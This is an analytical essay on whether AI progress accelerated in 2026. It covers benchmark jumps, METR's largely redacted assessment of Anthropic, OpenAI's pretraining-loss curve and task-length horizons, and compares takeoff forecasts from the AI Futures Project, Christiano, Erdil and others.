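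Suppose an index of AI capability rises 15 points a year and the next milestone is 60 points, or four years, away. A one-time jump of 10 points shortens the wait to three years and four months. If the rate instead doubles to 30 points a year, the wait is two years, and if it doubles again after a year, the wait is 18 months.

A jump and a doubled rate are hard to tell apart at first. The doubled rate takes eight months to add the 10 extra points that the jump adds on its first day. Much of the evidence from 2026 covers little more than eight months.

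### Why test scores leap

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

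Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose almost as steeply. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

Neither rise requires a jump in ability. Test designers often model the chance that an AI answers a question correctly with a logistic curve:

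chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and an AI's ability starts five logits below their difficulty and rises by one logit a month.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
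| Score | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The score gains 4 points in the first two months and 46 points between months four and six, although ability rises by the same amount in both periods. An agency whose rules took effect at 50% might dismiss the score and, two months later, have to act on it.

On the same scale, going from 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 is a rise of about 5.5 logits in eight months, or 0.7 a month. The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 6.6 logits in 14 months, or 0.5 a month. Ability therefore rose quickly on both tests, though a start and an end score can't show whether it rose steadily. The true rise was probably larger, because real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes scores climb more slowly as ability increases.

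Test design also contributes to sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Designers choose questions that current models fail, so scores on most new benchmarks start on the flat part of the curve, just before it steepens. Scores also depend on the setup, and adapting it raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points with the same model. Companies can also raise scores by training their models on similar problems. These jumps show that tests quickly become too easy, but they are poor evidence of a discontinuity in AI progress.

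### Looking for a change of slope

Researchers need a scale without a ceiling to detect a change in the rate of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by combining results from many benchmarks, so that harder tests can distinguish between models when easier ones no longer do.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the ECI and three other measures: the length of the tasks AI can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months of results from earlier data.

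On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines described progress best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This description includes a jump and a faster rate, but no compounding, because the rate along each line is constant. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted individual measures nearly as well, and the data can't rule them out.

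WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct ones. Work without such checks may not have sped up as much.

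Combined revenue growth can also speed up when no individual company is growing faster than before. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the yearly growth in leading AI companies' revenue as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. For example, if OpenAI started with four units of revenue and grew 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic started with one and grew tenfold every year, their combined revenue would grow 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

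### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

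The public estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It measures performance on well-specified tasks and includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of the table uses METR's figures to show how long three years of progress at the earlier rate would now take.

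| METR's figure | Acceleration | Time for three years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 19 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 13–24 months |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 | 12–33 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 26 months |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. An institution planning for a three-year interval would lose several months at the low end of this range and two years at the high end.

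The figure for all developers matters as much as the central one, because takeoff depends on the whole field. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI is causing a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled and the contributions add up, then without AI's help progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

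METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends heavily on whether this finding is correct, but it is one of the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's details of bottlenecks.

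### A new model family, a late catch-up or more chips

Some of the apparent acceleration may be a single jump. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as expected if the rate were still rising, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

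In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The unreleased models may not all be independent evidence. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay interprets each pair as different versions of the same underlying model.

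The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), gives a simpler explanation, that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, but Anthropic's models show no speedup then. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and was also about twofold. It is visible in the public models. Few people would credit the 2024 speedup to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough then. On this account, each company sped up once, and the leading edge of the field never reached four times its original pace.

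This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone. The comparison period starts in March 2024, so most of it falls after OpenAI sped up. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Another year of data could distinguish between the two accounts. If Anthropic's line stays straight at its new slope, a late catch-up would be enough to explain it. If the line steepens again, that would be much better evidence of compounding.

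Even if AI did speed up Anthropic's researchers, it may not deserve 80% of the credit. When each researcher can try more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour and the company triples its research compute to match, the extra labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The extra compute multiplies that by 1.6, for a threefold gain. Labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

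Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that run experiments, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the question. AI arguably still deserves credit for the gain if it was the reason for buying those chips, but the length of the interval depends more on where the gain comes from. A company can copy software immediately but has to wait for chips, so the part of the speedup that depends on more chips will last only as long as their supply keeps growing.

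### Evidence the public cannot check

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could black out anything it had not already made public. By METR's account, the company removed more than half of the most useful evidence from the published report, and its stated reason was to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. METR also says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

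The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. In METR's favour, it took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz also notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

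METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence earlier in the year. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. It relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. In its review, METR wrote that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, that people answer such surveys unreliably, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

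By August the disagreement was about whether AI had already doubled the pace of research. Anthropic's public risk report that month said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

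Given the central estimate, nothing in the public report was plainly false. But a legislator who read only that version would have learned that the company was below a threshold, without learning that it might already have crossed it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss seems to show a much larger acceleration. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is low when a model gives a high probability to each piece of text that comes next. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 of its models on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training.

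In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose on average by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. On the fitted lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the previous four years.

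Part of the explanation may be that the earlier period was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

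If gw is right, some of the progress that appeared after February was made in 2024 and 2025. Spreading the entire fall in loss evenly from 2022 to November 2026 gives about 0.043 a year, twice the early rate, and removes the sharp bend. The fall in loss would then slow once OpenAI had used up its backlog. If loss kept falling steeply through 2027, a backlog would be a hard way to explain it.

The measurements have their own weaknesses. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and the date of the break between them. OpenAI says the sample of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he says the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into pieces, which affects the score. How well a model predicts one company's code may also be a poor guide to its performance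 elsewhere.

AI can also become much more capable with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, with loss breaking sharply from its trend while the ECI and MCI, another capability index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article, reports that in December METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss scores individual predictions, whereas many capability tests let a model reason at length, so a model could predict text far better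 but improve only an ordinary amount on the tests. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone explains the mismatch, the sevenfold figure can't be read as sevenfold progress in capability.

Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He values loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss would also be a useful early signal for governments if companies published it before finishing and releasing each model.

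### Task length and its worn-out ruler

METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. It hires professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. The human times are those of a skilled newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker.

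The newsletter Understanding AI lists the estimates for several well-known models. The last column, calculated from those estimates, shows how quickly task length was doubling from each model to the next.

| Model | Release | Task length | Months per doubling since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
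| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The doubling time appears to have halved. But the last time-horizon estimate is very uncertain, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If we hold GPT-5's time horizon at three hours, the low end gives a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025, and the high end gives about six weeks.

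The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. If an AI completes nearly everything in a test, the results can't show where it would start to fail. Human times for the longest tasks are also mostly guesses, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect when it would matter most.

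Cotra's own forecast shows that the progress is real despite the uncertainty. In January 2026, when the leading model could handle tasks about five hours long, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

METR's trend in task length is more reliable than its individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because multiplying all the lengths by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong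 if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent acceleration look stronger, because AI took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, which covers most of the easy range, and then progressed faster through the harder range.

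A faster trend could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep up that rate once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their compute.

In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new set of evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations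 for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to how soon AI could do that research alone. The rapid trend in task length comes mainly from tasks that a computer can score.

### How much of the research AI does

Both companies have also tried to directly measure AI's share of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

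Whether AI "led" a piece of work is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models. If those models count too much work as AI-led, the 26% is too high, and a change in how they rate work could be mistaken for a change in the work itself. Like a test score, the share can also rise abruptly when AI improves steadily, because AI may become able to lead many similar tasks within a few months. And if people keep the most important decisions, AI may lead a quarter of the work without supplying a quarter of the progress.

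In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour human tasks its agents completed unaided had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October.

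On the logistic scale, that is a rise of about one logit in seven months, or 0.15 a month, compared with 0.7 a month for ARC-AGI-3 and 0.5 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks vary far more, which flattens the curve, and because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Researchers may also learn which tasks to hand over, which would push the success rate up. Doubling the share of completed tasks in seven months is still fast progress, though much slower than the gains on those benchmarks in the same year.

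The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these internal figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the lengths predicted from the same models' benchmark results. The predicted length is 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. For the most capable models in September, he calculates a predicted length of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.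 He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

The 80% threshold makes the gap look especially large. Some tasks in a real research group can't be completed, because the idea is wrong or the request makes no sense. If 15% are like that, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents could still complete only tasks of somewhat less than two to four hours in October, eight months after Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours on METR's benchmark.

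Neither company assumes that progress rises as fast as activity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls its eightfold increase in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers also write more code and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than either because research has many other possible bottlenecks. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

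## How long forecasters expect the interval to last

Forecasters who seem to disagree about the length of a takeoff are often measuring different parts of it. Many recent forecasts use four milestones from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines them roughly as follows.

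| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can do all of a leading AI company's coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all of the company's AI research and makes its human researchers obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

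Human-level AI would probably arrive between the first milestone and the third, since it has to match ordinary professionals but not the top experts. The time from an automated coder to superintelligence would therefore be longer than Bostrom's interval, which starts later, at human-level AI, and also ends at superintelligence. A forecaster who counts from the automated coder could predict two years, and one who counts from human-level AI could predict one year, for the same takeoff.

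### Davidson's three years and the single year of *AI 2027*

In 2023, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and probably less than another year to reach superintelligence. He expected this to happen much later than most forecasters do now. His model put AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose, but with newer data it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Davidson's forecast and a similar one by Cotra in 2020 were close on spending and the price of computation, but both expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%.

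The same error affects the length of the interval. Training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has been growing almost elevenfold a year. At that rate, it would take 3.9 years to cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. If efficiency grew by only 30% a year, it would take six years. Neither figure includes AI's help with research, which shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5 in his simulations. If the same factor applied now, 3.9 years would become about a year and a half.

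*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster takeoff, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The starting point differs from Davidson's, since an AI that can do all coding might not be able to do a fifth of all cognitive work.

The scenario was also earlier than its authors' median forecasts, although they considered 2027 the single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because he and other team members expected both a later start and slower automation.

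In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. That leaves 30% for one to three years and 40% for anything longer, including never. His model's estimate for three years was 43%. He raised it mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### The updates of 2026

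In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. For example, the predicted score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%.

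If the takeoff also ran at 65% of the predicted pace, the one-year interval in *AI 2027* would become about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this lengthened the interval to two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

But the pace of progress before AI does most of the research is weak evidence of the pace afterwards, when the length of the takeoff depends on how much AI's research speeds up further AI research. The indicators may also make the scenario look more accurate than it is. Naam calculates that the scenario's implied task lengths are more than 110 times those that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google.

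The group's median dates for an automated coder moved a long way during 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives faster growth in METR's task lengths as one reason for expecting an automated coder sooner. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks an automated coder must complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one. If task length doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

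By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that this quantity doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027.

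The median doesn't show how wide these forecasts are. Lifland gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. From August on, all the forecasts also assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible, so those forecasts describe the time available if no government or company chooses to slow down.

### Why an earlier start need not mean a shorter interval

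Suppose that AI needs 100 times today's effective compute to reach Davidson's 20% milestone and another 10,000 times as much to reach 100%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the first milestone is two years away and the interval lasts four years. Different discoveries could bring the start forward by the same year:

| What forecasters learn | Wait until 20% | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
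| Nothing new | 2 years | 4 years |
| The 20% milestone needs only a tenth as much compute | 1 year | 5 years |
| Both milestones need only a tenth as much | 1 year | 4 years |
| Effective compute grows a hundredfold a year | 1 year | 2 years |

Only faster growth shortens the interval. If the first milestone is easier than expected but the last is not, the interval gets longer.

In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, the median dates for an automated coder and for TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between them hardly changed. In August, the forecast date for coding automation moved earlier again, but the project also changed its model to include the training needed to turn a software improvement into a better AI. That change made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

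In the model, the step from automated coding to a superhuman AI researcher can take longer if coding is automated early. After coding, the next skill AI needs is research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and learn from the results. If coding is automated early because AI has become unusually good at code, its research taste may still be poor. An early automated coder would also have fewer chips for experiments than one that arrived after several more years of construction.

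In the August update, Brendan Halstead adjusted the length of the takeoff separately from its start. He shortened many of the longest simulated takeoffs because AI might speed up chip production. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would keep the time from an automated coder to TED-AI above six months.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecast more than any other evidence. If the pace of progress had risen 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In the trend behind *AI 2027*, progress doesn't reach that pace until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

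On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These odds imply a short gap between the two milestones, perhaps some months for the more confident forecasters. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

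They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations in which AI raises the pace 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup that each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
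| Extend the speedup that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method gives 2027 even without further acceleration, because the recent pace of progress is well above the historical one. The filtered simulations add the effect of further automation and reach the milestone several months sooner.

The February date deserves the least trust. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, fewer than 4% of simulations reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November, so filtering for that speedup keeps a small and unusual group. In the median simulation that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The evidence that AI has reached that level is mixed. The August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations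 that AI designed for them useful. When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

The five methods are not independent confirmations, because several rely on data from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's evidence for AI's 80% share, which is largely redacted.

The group considered whether wrong inputs or flaws in its model's structure had caused the model to miss the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion. Its earlier posts suggest some weak points. In December 2025 the group had moved its forecast for coding automation three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. METR's report suggested that this early speedup was already large. In August the group set the current pace at 15 points a year on Epoch's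 capability index. That was about Anthropic's pace before October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and METR put Anthropic's later pace at about 29. Halstead had also warned that the group's input data dated from December and did not precisely account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains.

The model may have been less wrong than it seemed if METR overestimated AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had previously shown that a 1.6-fold acceleration was possible if AI made each researcher work seven times as fast. He now finds a sevenfold speedup implausible. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, that speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI.

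When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast with frontier AI as with GPT-5.2, a speedup that Tadepalli calculates would raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%. The comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, the survey result makes a 70% increase in pace harder to accept on staff reports alone.

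His other objection, which matters more for the interval, is that METR studied AI's effect on AI research, so its report contains no evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. If AI needs data from hospitals, courts or factories to master the work done there, that step could take years even after AI research is fully automated.

### What Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

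Christiano, who proposed the output test for slow takeoff in 2018, now gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*, interview published on 16 November). Patel describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano himself describes systems much better than humans at almost everything, with which people would have very little chance of competing. Cotra likewise finds that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation if the recent acceleration compounds.

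Christiano gives a probability for a date and doesn't estimate the interval, but the date does limit how long the interval could be. If AI is still below human level today and superintelligence arrives by November 2027, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence must be less than a year. The other two thirds of his probability could include a slightly later arrival of superintelligence, a long interval or a late start to the interval.

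*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He still expects rapid progress in the near term, including AI by the end of 2027 that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

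Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how likely a "software-only singularity" is, meaning an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from outside. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. As a result, he expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

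Suppose, using invented numbers, that both men gave an 80% chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2029. If one man put the chance of a large, rapid acceleration after that at 70%, his overall chance of an explosion would be 56%. If the other put it at 25%, his would be 20%. Two people could therefore agree on when AI will take over AI research and still disagree about an explosion as much as these two do in their published forecasts, because they differ on whether a large, rapid acceleration would follow.

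The premise affects the length of the interval even more than it affects the date. On the explosive path, years of progress fit into months. On the path Erdil considers more likely, AI could pass the 20% milestone in, say, 2029 and reach full automation in 2040, 11 years later. A forecaster who is unsure which path is right may therefore assign a fairly low probability to an interval of three or four years, even if the two paths average out to about that length.

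Mowshowitz's view falls between theirs. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if companies that made no effort to slow down didn't have something close to one by the end of 2028. Unlike Tadepalli, he expects such a system to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence.

### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

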